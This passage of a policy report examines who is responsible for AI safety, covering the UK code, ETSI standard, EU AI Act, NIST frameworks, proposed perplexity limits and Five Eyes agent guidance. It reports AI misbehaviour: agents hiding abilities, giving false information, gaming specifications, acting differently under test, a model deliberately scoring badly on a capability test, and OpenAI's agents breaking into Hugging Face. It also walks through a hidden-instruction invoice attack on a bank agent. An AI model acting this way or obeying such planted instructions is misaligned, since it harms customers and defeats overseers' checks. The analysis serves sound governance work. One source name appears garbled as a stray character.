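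In the United States and the United Kingdom, where outside testing is voluntary, the developer usually still makes the final decision.

### A worked example: a bank's agent

Suppose a bank rents a model from a developer and builds an agent on it. Customers can ask the agent about their spending and upload bills for it to pay. A customer uploads an invoice from a criminal. The file contains an instruction, hidden from the customer, to send £5,000 to another account, and the agent sends the money.

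Several safeguards could have prevented the loss. The table shows who should act first on each, and how the UK code divides the same work. In the code, a "system operator" is an organisation that puts an AI system to use.

| Safeguard | Who should act first | UK code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model's resistance to hidden instructions before release | Developer | Developer |
| Warn of weaknesses that remain | Developer | Developer tells the operator, who tells end-users |
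| Correct a flaw in the model | Developer | Developer supplies the update where possible; operator passes it on |
| Limit the accounts and payments the agent can reach | Bank | Developer and operator |
| Test the finished agent | Bank | Operator, with the developer's support |
| Require a person to approve large or unusual payments | Bank | Developer, operator or both |
| Keep and check records of what the agent does | Bank | Operator |
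| Explain the agent's limits to customers | Bank | Operator, with information from the developer |
| Read a payment request before approving it | Customer | No specific duty |

The bank comes first on more lines than the developer, but this does not refute the argument for developers' primary responsibility, because the lines are not equally important. The developer's work protects every business that rents the model, while the bank's protects only its own customers. Still, the bank could have prevented a loss like this one, even with a weak model, through a simple rule that the agent may pay only accounts the customer has used before.

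But if a criminal used the same model to design a weapon, the bank's payment limits would be irrelevant, and the developer would control most of the effective safeguards. The case for holding developers primarily responsible is therefore strongest for dangerous capabilities of the model itself and weakest for harms that arise from how one organisation uses it.

Fault for the lost £5,000 depends heavily on what the developer told the bank. Most of the fault is the bank's if it let the agent pay anyone despite the developer's warning that the model often followed hidden instructions. Much more of it is the developer's if the developer found the weakness in testing and did not tell the bank. The customer saw an ordinary invoice and had little chance to prevent the loss unless the bank displayed the payment and asked for approval.

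### How British and European rules divide the work

In the code, the UK government lists who is "primarily responsible" for 12 of the 13 principles. Developers alone are primarily responsible for one, on documenting data, models and prompts. Developers and system operators share primary responsibility for the other 11, three of them also with "data custodians", who control the data a system uses. The government lists no one for the remaining principle, on communicating with users, but most of its provisions are for operators. This division is close to the one in the bank example, and it gives developers a much less special position than the five-premise argument does.

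Some of the difference comes from definitions. The code counts anyone who creates or adapts a model or a system as a developer, so a bank that builds its own agent would probably be both a developer and an operator. A duty that "developers" share under the code may therefore fall on the bank rather than the company that trained the model. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard based on the code, keeps the 13 principles and indicates who is primarily responsible for each.

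*Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, equates the code's developers with "providers" under the EU AI Act and its system operators with "deployers". This comparison is a useful first approximation, but an organisation can move from one role to the other under the Act.

If the bank's agent only answers questions and pays bills, it would probably fall outside the Act's high-risk category, though the bank would still have to make sure customers knew they were dealing with an AI. If the bank let the agent assess people for loans, it would become high-risk, because the Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. A bank that built such a system and ran it under its own name would be its provider and have heavier duties.

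A bank that adapted someone else's general-purpose assistant for lending would end up in the same position. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, as amended in July 2026, the assistant's original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might therefore release the original provider from helping the bank, which would still have a provider's duties.

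Under a separate rule, companies that supply a model or another component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Developers of open-weight general-purpose models therefore still have some duties to the businesses that build on those models.

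*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the result as a system in which obligations pass down the supply chain through mandatory information sharing and cooperation. This fits the bank example better than a rule that makes one party responsible for everything, because the loss happens when nobody combines the developer's knowledge of how the model fails with the bank's knowledge of what the agent can access.

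For now, EU officials can enforce more of the developer's duties than of the bank's. The Commission can already enforce the duties of general-purpose model developers, and 高 reports that the Commission has opened a channel for downstream companies to complain about a developer's documentation or security. But the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the loan assessor, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into other products.

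### What 272 experts thought

The most systematic evidence of informed opinion is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous ratings and reasons. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who began it, 214 completed every round.

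The experts rated the responsibility of seven types of actor for 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to weapons and cyberattacks. The actors were general-purpose developers, specialised developers, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance actors, users and affected stakeholders. Affected stakeholders are people whom an AI system affects indirectly, such as someone whose loan application it rejects. The scale ran from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible". Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

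General-purpose developers received median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and governance actors received the same ratings for most of them. Affected stakeholders received 2 to 3, although the experts considered them and users the most vulnerable. One expert warned that holding affected people responsible "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". The experts also gave deployers a moderate or high share of responsibility for many of the risks.

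These ratings are good evidence of whom knowledgeable people expect to act, and some evidence on factual matters, such as who has the skills to fix a model. But they cannot prove that developers have a moral duty, and they do not create a legal one. The authors accept that disagreement about responsibility is "largely normative", so more data would not settle it.

The survey also provides limited evidence about the five-premise argument because the experts gave one rating that combined obligation, capability and causal influence. Capability and causal influence are close to what the first three premises claim about developers, so a high rating partly reflects agreement with those premises rather than independent support for the conclusion. The combined rating cannot show whether developers and governance actors scored highly for the same reasons. For example, the experts may have thought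 that developers were most able to act and governments most obliged to.

The panel was not representative of the people involved. It included 102 experts from universities, 12 from governments and only nine from frontier AI companies, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which paid for the study and reviewed its design, might prefer responsibility to rest with the companies that train models. But the authors report that the bank did not influence how the data were collected or analysed, and anyone can check the public ratings.

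Even with these weaknesses, the study counts against the idea that developers alone hold primary responsibility. The experts ranked two groups as most responsible, and the study concluded that voluntary action by developers would not be enough, partly because competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. Two groups can share primary responsibility if they have different duties. Developers should make their models safer without waiting for an order, and public bodies should set the requirements and check whether developers have met them.

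The study is less useful for deciding which public body should do this, because it defined a governance actor as anyone who creates or enforces laws, regulations, standards or guidelines. That definition groups Congress, the EU AI Office and NIST together, despite their very different powers.

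## What standards bodies do

Standards bodies such as NIST write down what good practice is and how to measure it. Developers, their customers and sometimes courts can then compare what a company did with the agreed text.

### How standards bodies write a standard

Many international AI standards come from a joint committee of two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution. A member proposes a standard, and if enough others agree, a working group of experts drafts it. The national bodies then comment and vote, usually more than once. At the main vote, a draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process typically takes about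 three years, roughly the time between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

The experts come from companies, universities, consultancies and governments. ISO expects them to reach consensus, meaning that no important group keeps opposing a substantial point. ISO doesn't pay them, so a large company can send several people to years of meetings while a charity may struggle to send one. Committees need the companies' technical knowledge, but companies then help write the standards that others will use to judge them.

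NIST, a government agency, writes its own frameworks after asking for public comments. Its main AI framework took about 18 months, and more than 240 organisations commented on the drafts. But the United States leaves most formal standards to private bodies, and NIST can only try to give those bodies a head start. One way it does this is by writing a "zero draft", which NIST describes as a preliminary text, as thorough as possible, that goes into the private sector's standardisation process.

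### Procedures and results

A process standard sets out what an organisation should do, while a performance standard sets out what its product should achieve. For example, NIST publishes a performance standard for American fuel pumps, under which a pump in service may be wrong by no more than 6 cubic inches when it delivers 5 gallons, an error of about 0.5%. A process standard might instead require the filling station to check its pumps every month and put a named employee in charge. A station could follow that procedure exactly and still give customers less fuel than they paid for, if the employee used a faulty measuring can.

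The best-known AI standards are process standards, largely because nobody has agreed on how to measure whether a system is safe. A process standard also suits very different systems and does not go out of date each time models improve. But a company can meet one with a procedure that doesn't work. In June, for example, OpenAI would have met a standard that required only a monitoring tool and someone on call to respond to it, yet its hacking test continued.

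A performance standard would be stricter only if its test measured the right thing. A model might pass because the test was too easy, or because its developer had trained it on the questions.

### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress instructed it to write a voluntary one. The framework has four functions and is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI.

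| Function | What the organisation does | Example: a developer preparing a release |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibility | Decides who can stop the release |
| Map | Works out what the system is for and what could go wrong | Lists help with biological weapons as a risk |
| Measure | Tests for the risks and tracks them | Tests how much the model helps a novice |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, acts on them and decides whether to go ahead | Adds safeguards, then releases, delays or cancels |

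NIST divides the functions into 72 subcategories, each a sentence or two long. It also publishes profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular technology or use. The generative AI profile, published in July 2024, covers 12 risks, from invented facts to information about weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions. Organisations can write their own profiles to compare what they do now with what they want to do.

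NIST does not check whether anyone follows its AI Risk Management Framework, and it issues no certificates. The framework's content is also open to political pressure. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

One subcategory, Measure 2.6, deals directly with safety. Under it, an organisation should regularly evaluate its system for safety risks. Before deployment it should demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk does not exceed the risk tolerance, and that the system can fail safely.

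Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a suitable test, in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps with and without the model, and the developer measures how much the model raises their success rate. Say 10% succeed without the model and 16% with it. The developer adds safeguards and repeats the test, and the success rate with the model falls to 12%. It records both results, plans how to monitor the model after release and makes sure it can switch the model off. If the developer had decided beforehand to tolerate a rise of up to three percentage points, it could reasonably claim to have satisfied Measure 2.6 for this risk.

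A rival that tolerated a rise of ten points could make the same claim without adding the safeguards. Another subcategory, Map 1.5, covers only whether an organisation has determined and documented its risk tolerance, and NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST also left developers to decide how many novices to test, who should run the test and how closely the simulation should resemble real laboratory work.

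NIST had a good reason not to set a risk tolerance. An error rate that is harmless in film recommendations could kill people in a system that calculates drug doses. But this reason is much weaker for biological weapons, because an outbreak would threaten the same public whichever company's model had helped to cause it. NIST did add that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them, but the organisation itself judges whether that point has come. Some developers have tried to fill the gap with their own safety frameworks, though the public has no say in the limits they set. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards.

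### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published their standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. Like the NIST framework, it is a process standard. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign roles, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping records of where training data came from. The organisation decides which controls apply and has to justify leaving any out.

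Unlike the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 offers certification. ISO does not issue the certificates. A company hires an independent certification body, whose auditors first read the company's documents and then check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

Certification means that an outside auditor has reviewed the company's evidence and could have refused approval, which is more than NIST's framework offers. But auditors examine how the company manages AI and do not test whether a model is dangerous. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, and it can limit the certificate to part of its business. In the example of the biological weapons test, both developers could obtain a certificate if they had followed their own procedures. A customer can therefore take a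 certificate as evidence that the company is orderly, but not that the model is safe.

### Agents and security controls

NIST publishes a catalogue of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls, which federal agencies have to use for their own systems. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays", which are selections from this catalogue adapted to AI. The proposal covered five situations, including a single AI agent, several agents working together and the work of AI developers.

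One control in the catalogue is least privilege, which means giving a user only the access that a task requires. Under this control, the agent at the bank in the earlier example would be able to pay existing payees but not add new ones. An auditor can check this by trying to make the agent pay someone who is not an existing payee, so the control is much closer to a performance standard than "manage your risks" is.

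In early 2026 NIST and CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents and started an initiative to support industry-led standards for them. NIST also began work on how to identify agents and control what they can access. A shared method of identifying agents might have helped Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. Such a method would be less useful against agents that steal credentials or hide where they come from.

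### The consortium's new remit

NIST develops many of its measurement methods with outside organisations. In 2023 it founded the AI Safety Institute Consortium for this purpose, and more than 280 organisations joined. On 29 May, NIST (2026) announced in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, that it had renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and was revising the scope of its research.

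The two founding texts have similar wording. In NIST's *Federal Register Notice* of November 2023, the consortium's task was to find techniques and metrics to promote the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy" AI, particularly the most advanced systems. In the 2026 notice, NIST kept most of that sentence but ended it with "the development and use of AI", dropping the words "responsible", "safe" and "trustworthy". The word "safety" had been removed from CAISI's name a year earlier.

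NIST now wants the consortium to concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of AI systems developed in the United States. NIST says on its application page for new members that it chose some areas of work according to "current domestic priorities". Existing members must sign an amendment accepting the changes.

Much of the safety work could survive this. Of the six new task groups, one restarts the consortium's earlier work on chemical and biological security, another looks for gaps in the science of evaluating AI, and a third will write templates for documenting models and tests. A good test of whether a model helps people make weapons is just as useful whatever the consortium is called. But NIST has limited staff, and its priorities affect which tests will exist in two years.

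### Perplexity as a limit on AI

A few months after NIST renamed its consortium, the companies began to propose measures themselves. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) pointed out that this left open how to measure the pace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), responded on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposing that developers use a measure called perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

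Perplexity comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −log *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, and lower scores are better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, so it is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

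OpenAI tests its models on internal computer code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman favored perplexity as the measure. They did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what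 would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity has advantages. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has held up well as a measure of progress, while many tests of AI have become useless because models now get nearly everything right. Researchers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which could give earlier warning than tests of the finished model.

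Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published the losses of Anthropic's own models and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The companies' scores are not comparable. Each company tests its models on its own private code, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reported. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one model splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its average loss is 0.90. If the other splits it into 1,200 shorter tokens, its average is 0.75. On OpenAI's scale, that would look like the difference between GPT-4 and a model that solves open problems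 in mathematics. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, but the companies would still need to use the same file.

A more basic problem is that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, developers reward a model for good results. The Rupture Brief cited Kaplan's figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. A third model, o3, has roughly the same loss and scores 149, according to Lorica. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining although they are almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss might therefore have allowed nearly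 all the progress between those two models.

Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". This is a strong objection to using perplexity by itself, but a much weaker one to Pachocki's proposal, which based limits on "perplexity and other measurements" and acknowledged that perplexity does not capture progress outside pretraining.

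Anyone who sets a perplexity limit should expect to revise it, because governments have already had this trouble with another measure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI based extra scrutiny on how much computation a developer used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group, found that this measure had been "steadily breaking down" as developers turned to other ways of improving models. In early 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that laws in several countries were based on the assumption that progress comes from larger-scale pretraining.

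### Turning a company's proposal into a standard

The companies would first need to agree on a definition of pre-training perplexity precise enough for two laboratories to test the same model and get the same number. The definition would have to specify the text, the unit and the point in training at which to measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could fairly easily make one dataset for testing every frontier company's models. The third party would have to keep the dataset secret, because a model that had seen the text in training would look stronger than it was, and a company that knew the text could train its model to do badly on it.

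A company might want its model to score poorly because, under a limit, a poor score would allow the company to continue. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once. To catch subtler ones, auditors would need to read the company's training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

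The standard would need other measures alongside perplexity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a statistical method for putting the results of many tests on a single scale, which captures what a model learns after pretraining. Anthropic has suggested tracking what happens inside companies. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these figures from within the company.

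Even good measures would slow progress less than they seemed to. While a limit was in force, companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly once someone relaxed or broke the limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research into training methods too. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than none if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because companies could amend the limit later.

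The companies have the data and expertise to choose the measure, but they should not choose it alone, because any choice will favour some of them. For example, a limit on pretraining would least restrict the company that gains most from reinforcement learning. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic chose its preferred measures for this reason, but a rival could reasonably suspect it. According to thezvi, Altman linked the idea to the White House accord, in which companies agreed to establish safety standards. Rivals will still have reason for suspicion if the companies write those standards among themselves.

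NIST is a better candidate to lead the work in the United States. It has long experience with measurement, and its consortium already has a group on evaluation methods that companies, universities and non-profits can join. Its new task of promoting American AI is a reason to include foreign experts and explain each choice publicly.

Choosing the limit is a different kind of decision from choosing the measure. Scientists can find out what models with a loss of 0.70 tend to be able to do, but they can't determine from that how much risk to accept for the sake of better medicines or faster research. NIST left this question open in Measure 2.6. When the public is at risk, a government that voters can remove should answer it. Altman and Brockman seem to partly agree, since they wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

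### Measurement before enforcement

Even if a standards body had a measure and a limit, it could not inspect a developer's computers, compel the developer to run a test or punish it for exceeding the limit. NIST has none of these powers, and a certification body can at most withhold or withdraw a certificate. A developer could therefore ignore a perplexity standard and carry on training.

The usual reply is that any enforcer would first need shared measures, and the inspection of fuel pumps supports this. State and local officials, not NIST, inspect filling stations, and they can order a station to stop using a bad pump. They can do this fairly only because everyone has agreed on how to test a pump and on a maximum error of 6 cubic inches. If Congress created an AI regulator and told it to enforce a limit on perplexity, its inspectors could not yet tell whether OpenAI's latest model or Anthropic's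 was closer to the limit.

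## What the cyber security agencies do

The NCSC and CISA spend most of their time defending against ordinary hacking, but in 2023 they began publishing joint advice on AI. Like NIST's framework, the advice is voluntary for AI companies, but it is more concrete.

### The 2023 guidelines

The NCSC published its *Guidelines for secure AI system development* on 27 November 2023, less than four weeks after Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The NCSC led the work with CISA. Another 21 agencies and ministries joined them, including some from every G7 country, according to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors.

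CISA stressed that the guidelines apply to every type of AI system, not only the frontier models the summit had focused on. They cover a spam filter that learns from examples as well as the model behind ChatGPT. The agencies divided the life of a system into four stages.

| Stage | Some of the recommendations |
|---|---|
| Secure design | Work out what would happen if an attacker compromised the system or it behaved unexpectedly. Restrict the actions it can trigger. Make users opt in to riskier capabilities |
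| Secure development | Hold AI suppliers to the standards that apply to other software. Record where training data came from and how the model might fail. Be able to restore a good version after an attack |
| Secure deployment | Test the system's security before release. Share a cryptographic hash of the model's files, a kind of fingerprint that reveals tampering. Give customers audit logs at no extra charge |
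| Secure operation and maintenance | Watch for sudden and gradual changes in behaviour. Log what users type in, so that investigators can reconstruct an attack. Install updates automatically by default |

Many of the recommendations depend on the word "appropriate". For example, a provider should put appropriate restrictions on what its AI can do and carry out appropriate security tests. The bank in the earlier example could set its agent's payment limit at £50 or £50,000 and call either figure appropriate. One rule could hardly suit both spam filters and bank agents, but this wording gives an auditor little to check. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, NCSC official Claire W promised regular reviews and invited feedback on how organisations had used the advice, but the agencies did not require anyone to provide it.

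The guidelines are clearer about who should be responsible. The provider of any component of an AI system "should take responsibility for the security outcomes of users further down the supply chain". A provider that cannot remove a risk should tell those users what risk they are accepting and how to use the component securely.

The phrase "security outcomes" makes this a demanding standard. Offering a security setting is not enough if most of a provider's customers never find it and hackers break in. But the agencies' guidelines describe what providers ought to do, and a customer cannot sue over a break-in based on the guidelines alone.

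### Secure by design

The agencies took this division of labour from "secure by design", an approach to ordinary software that CISA, the NCSC and several partners had set out earlier in 2023. Under that approach, makers should build security in from the start instead of leaving customers to add it.

Suppose a company sells a million internet routers that all have the password "admin", with a manual telling owners to change it. Many owners never open the manual, and hackers take over their routers. The company could instead give each router its own password in the factory. This would shift the burden from customers to the company, because customers would be safe without doing anything.

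Secure by design has three principles: makers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, be radically transparent and accountable, and have leaders who treat security as a business priority. The recommendation on free audit logs applies the first principle. In 2023 Chinese hackers read American officials' emails on Microsoft's servers, and the State Department noticed only because it had paid extra for detailed logs. Customers with cheaper subscriptions did not have these logs.

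The agencies admit that this takes significant resources but argue that it prevents costly redesigns later. AI developers also face a technical obstacle. Unlike a router company, which knows how to set a million different passwords, no AI developer knows how to make a language model reliably ignore malicious instructions hidden in the documents it reads. The same agencies wrote in 2026 that strong controls on an AI agent's inputs can only "partially mitigate" many common risks. Developers therefore cannot yet offer a fully secure default, so their duty to warn customers matters more than a router company's.

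### From British code to European standard

In January 2025, Britain turned the guidelines into a voluntary code of practice, which is closer to a standard. In a public consultation beforehand, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan. The code added a fifth stage for the end of a system's life. Under the code, an organisation that retires a model should securely delete it along with its data.

The UK government also separated requirements, marked "shall", from recommendations, marked "should". For example, developers "shall" test the security of every model they release, and they "should" use independent testers. The code is voluntary, so even the requirements bind only those who choose to follow it. Customers can still use the distinction to ask a supplier exactly which requirements it has met. Under the code, an organisation that buys from an outside provider should make sure that the provider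 follows the code too. A large bank could insist on this, but a small charity would probably have to accept the developer's terms.

The government then submitted the code to ETSI, one of three bodies that the EU recognises as writers of European standards. ETSI published a first version as a technical specification in April 2025. It then consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries (ETSI, *A world first*, 2026) and made the text a full European standard, which it announced on 14 January 2026 (ETSI, 2026). The UK government has promised to update the British code to match (*AI cyber security code of practice*, 2025).

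The joint advice became a European standard in a little over two years, whereas a typical ISO standard takes three. The standard is still voluntary. ETSI says it can support the cyber security provisions of the EU AI Act, but the catalogue of Estonia's standards body lists no directive or regulation linked to it. Meeting the standard is good evidence that a company has worked carefully, but it does not automatically prove compliance with EU law.

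The ETSI standard covers systems that organisations intend to deploy in the real world. It arguably would not cover the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release that model.

### The 2026 guidance on agents

The newest major document in this line, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), concerns AI agents and appeared on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA, the NSA, the NCSC and the cyber security centres of Canada and New Zealand. Their five countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

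The agencies' main advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. In one of their examples, a company uses an agent to install security patches and, to make this easy, lets it change any file on its computers. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the evidence of any intrusion. The employee did not need to break into anything, because the agent already had permission to delete the logs.

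The agencies would prevent this by limiting the agent to the files it needs, denying it write access to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it. They also insist that people, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

The cyber security agencies go further into AI safety than they did in 2023. They warn that an agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might switch off security updates, because updates require a restart. Researchers call this specification gaming, where a system satisfies the literal goal but defeats its purpose. The agencies also warn that some AI systems have hidden their abilities or given false information, and that agents may behave differently when someone is testing them. Until security practices and tests improve, the agencies say, organisations should "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly"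 and prefer arrangements they can reverse.

This advice moves some of the burden back to the customer. Developers still have many tasks, including adversarial testing and building in ways for people to interrupt an agent. But the customer now has to decide which jobs are low-risk, which permissions to grant and when to trust the agent with more. A small business is no better able to inspect a model than it was in 2023. The agencies had little choice, because customers can't rely on a secure product unless one is available.

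Ten weeks after the guidance appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests. The agencies had recommended monitoring agents' internal reasoning, which OpenAI was not doing in those tests. They had also warned that agents could spread problems through hidden channels, much as OpenAI's agents did on their improvised message board. But the agencies had imagined this starting when an attacker took control of one agent, and nobody had taken control of OpenAI's agents.

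CISA (2026) asked its subscribers to "read and implement" the guidance. No AI company had to do either.

### What the agencies can compel

CISA's strongest tool is the binding operational directive, an order to federal civilian agencies to protect their computers against a known or suspected threat. Congress granted this power in a 2014 federal information security law that exempts military and intelligence systems. In a November 2021 directive, for example, CISA gave agencies two weeks to fix recent software flaws that hackers were already exploiting.

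A directive to federal agencies can hurt a company without binding it. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security, now CISA's parent department, ordered civilian agencies to find and remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. Kaspersky lost those customers, but it did not have to change its product, and it kept selling to American households until the Commerce Department banned new sales in 2024 under a different law.

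CISA could presumably issue a similar order about an AI model that endangered government networks. Agencies would have to remove or restrict the model, but its developer could still offer it to everyone else.

Congress has given CISA some powers over private companies. It can subpoena internet providers to find out who owns a vulnerable device in critical infrastructure, and a 2022 law required it to write rules under which infrastructure operators must report serious cyber attacks within 72 hours. Neither power covers a decision to train or release a model. CISA also does little model testing, which is mainly the job of CAISI and the NSA.

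The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cannot inspect a developer, demand access to a model or fine a company that ignores its advice. That advice can be enforced only when another body adopts it. British regulators of services such as energy and water, for example, use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework to assess the operators they oversee, and can impose penalties. No British regulator does this for frontier models.

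As part of GCHQ, the NCSC can draw on secret intelligence about foreign hackers. Companies under attack have reason to call it because it will help them and cannot punish them. If it could fine them, some might be slower to call.

### CISA's lost staff

CISA has had fewer people to do this work since 2025. Nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of the workforce, had left or stopped active service by mid-2025, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026). Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026) described buyouts, early retirements, cancelled contracts and less capacity to hunt for intruders. The administration reportedly moved some of the remaining staff to immigration work.

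Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, attributed the planned cuts to ending CISA's work on election security. But Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025) found that election work accounted for only 14 of the positions to be cut. The request would also have reduced the division that deals with companies and other outside groups from 200 positions to 53, and the risk management division from 179 to 58. An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) offered another explanation, that Trump associates CISA with its former director, Chris Krebs, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election.

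The administration has since tried to both rebuild and shrink CISA. In March 2026 its acting director, Nick Andersen, announced plans to hire more than 300 people. In April the White House proposed a 2027 budget that would cut CISA's funding by $707 million. The net reduction would be about $360 million after transfers and new hires, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s FY27 budget would cut $700M from CISA and kill election security* (2026). Estimates of the jobs at risk range from 766 full-time employees (Axios) to 900 (Clark and Mannix, *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, 2026).

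DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that by September about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance. Even if CISA hired more than 300 people and lost nobody else, it would replace only about a third of those who left.

The effect on CISA's work is harder to measure. Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that industry leaders and local officials had told a senator of "reduced responsiveness and support". The members of Congress who asked for an investigation were Democrats, with a political interest in the answer, but the question is fair. The same week, federal agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated code against critical infrastructure.

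CISA could still publish its guidance on agents after losing these people, since a small team can write a document, but helping a hospital or a water company apply it takes many more people. The June executive order has also added to CISA's work.

Outsiders know less about the NCSC's capacity because the British government funds it from a combined intelligence budget and publishes only the total. Demand for its help has grown. The NCSC handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before.

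### Well-protected models that are still dangerous

In the 2023 guidelines, the agencies call cyber security "a necessary precondition" for the safety of AI systems. They are right, because a thief who steals a model's weights can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, which undoes much of the developer's safety work. But security alone is not enough, because a model whose weights are perfectly protected could still explain to a paying customer how to make a pathogen more infectious.

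The agencies knew this and excluded tests for "safety or fairness" from the guidelines. Their later documents cover more, but unevenly.

| Safety question | 2023 guidelines | UK code and ETSI standard | 2026 guidance on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider steal or tamper with the model? | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Can hidden instructions take over the system? | Yes | Yes | Yes, in detail |
| Can a legitimate user turn it to harmful ends? | Partly | Partly | Partly |
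| Can it do harm without an attacker or a malicious user? | Partly | Partly | Yes, for agents |
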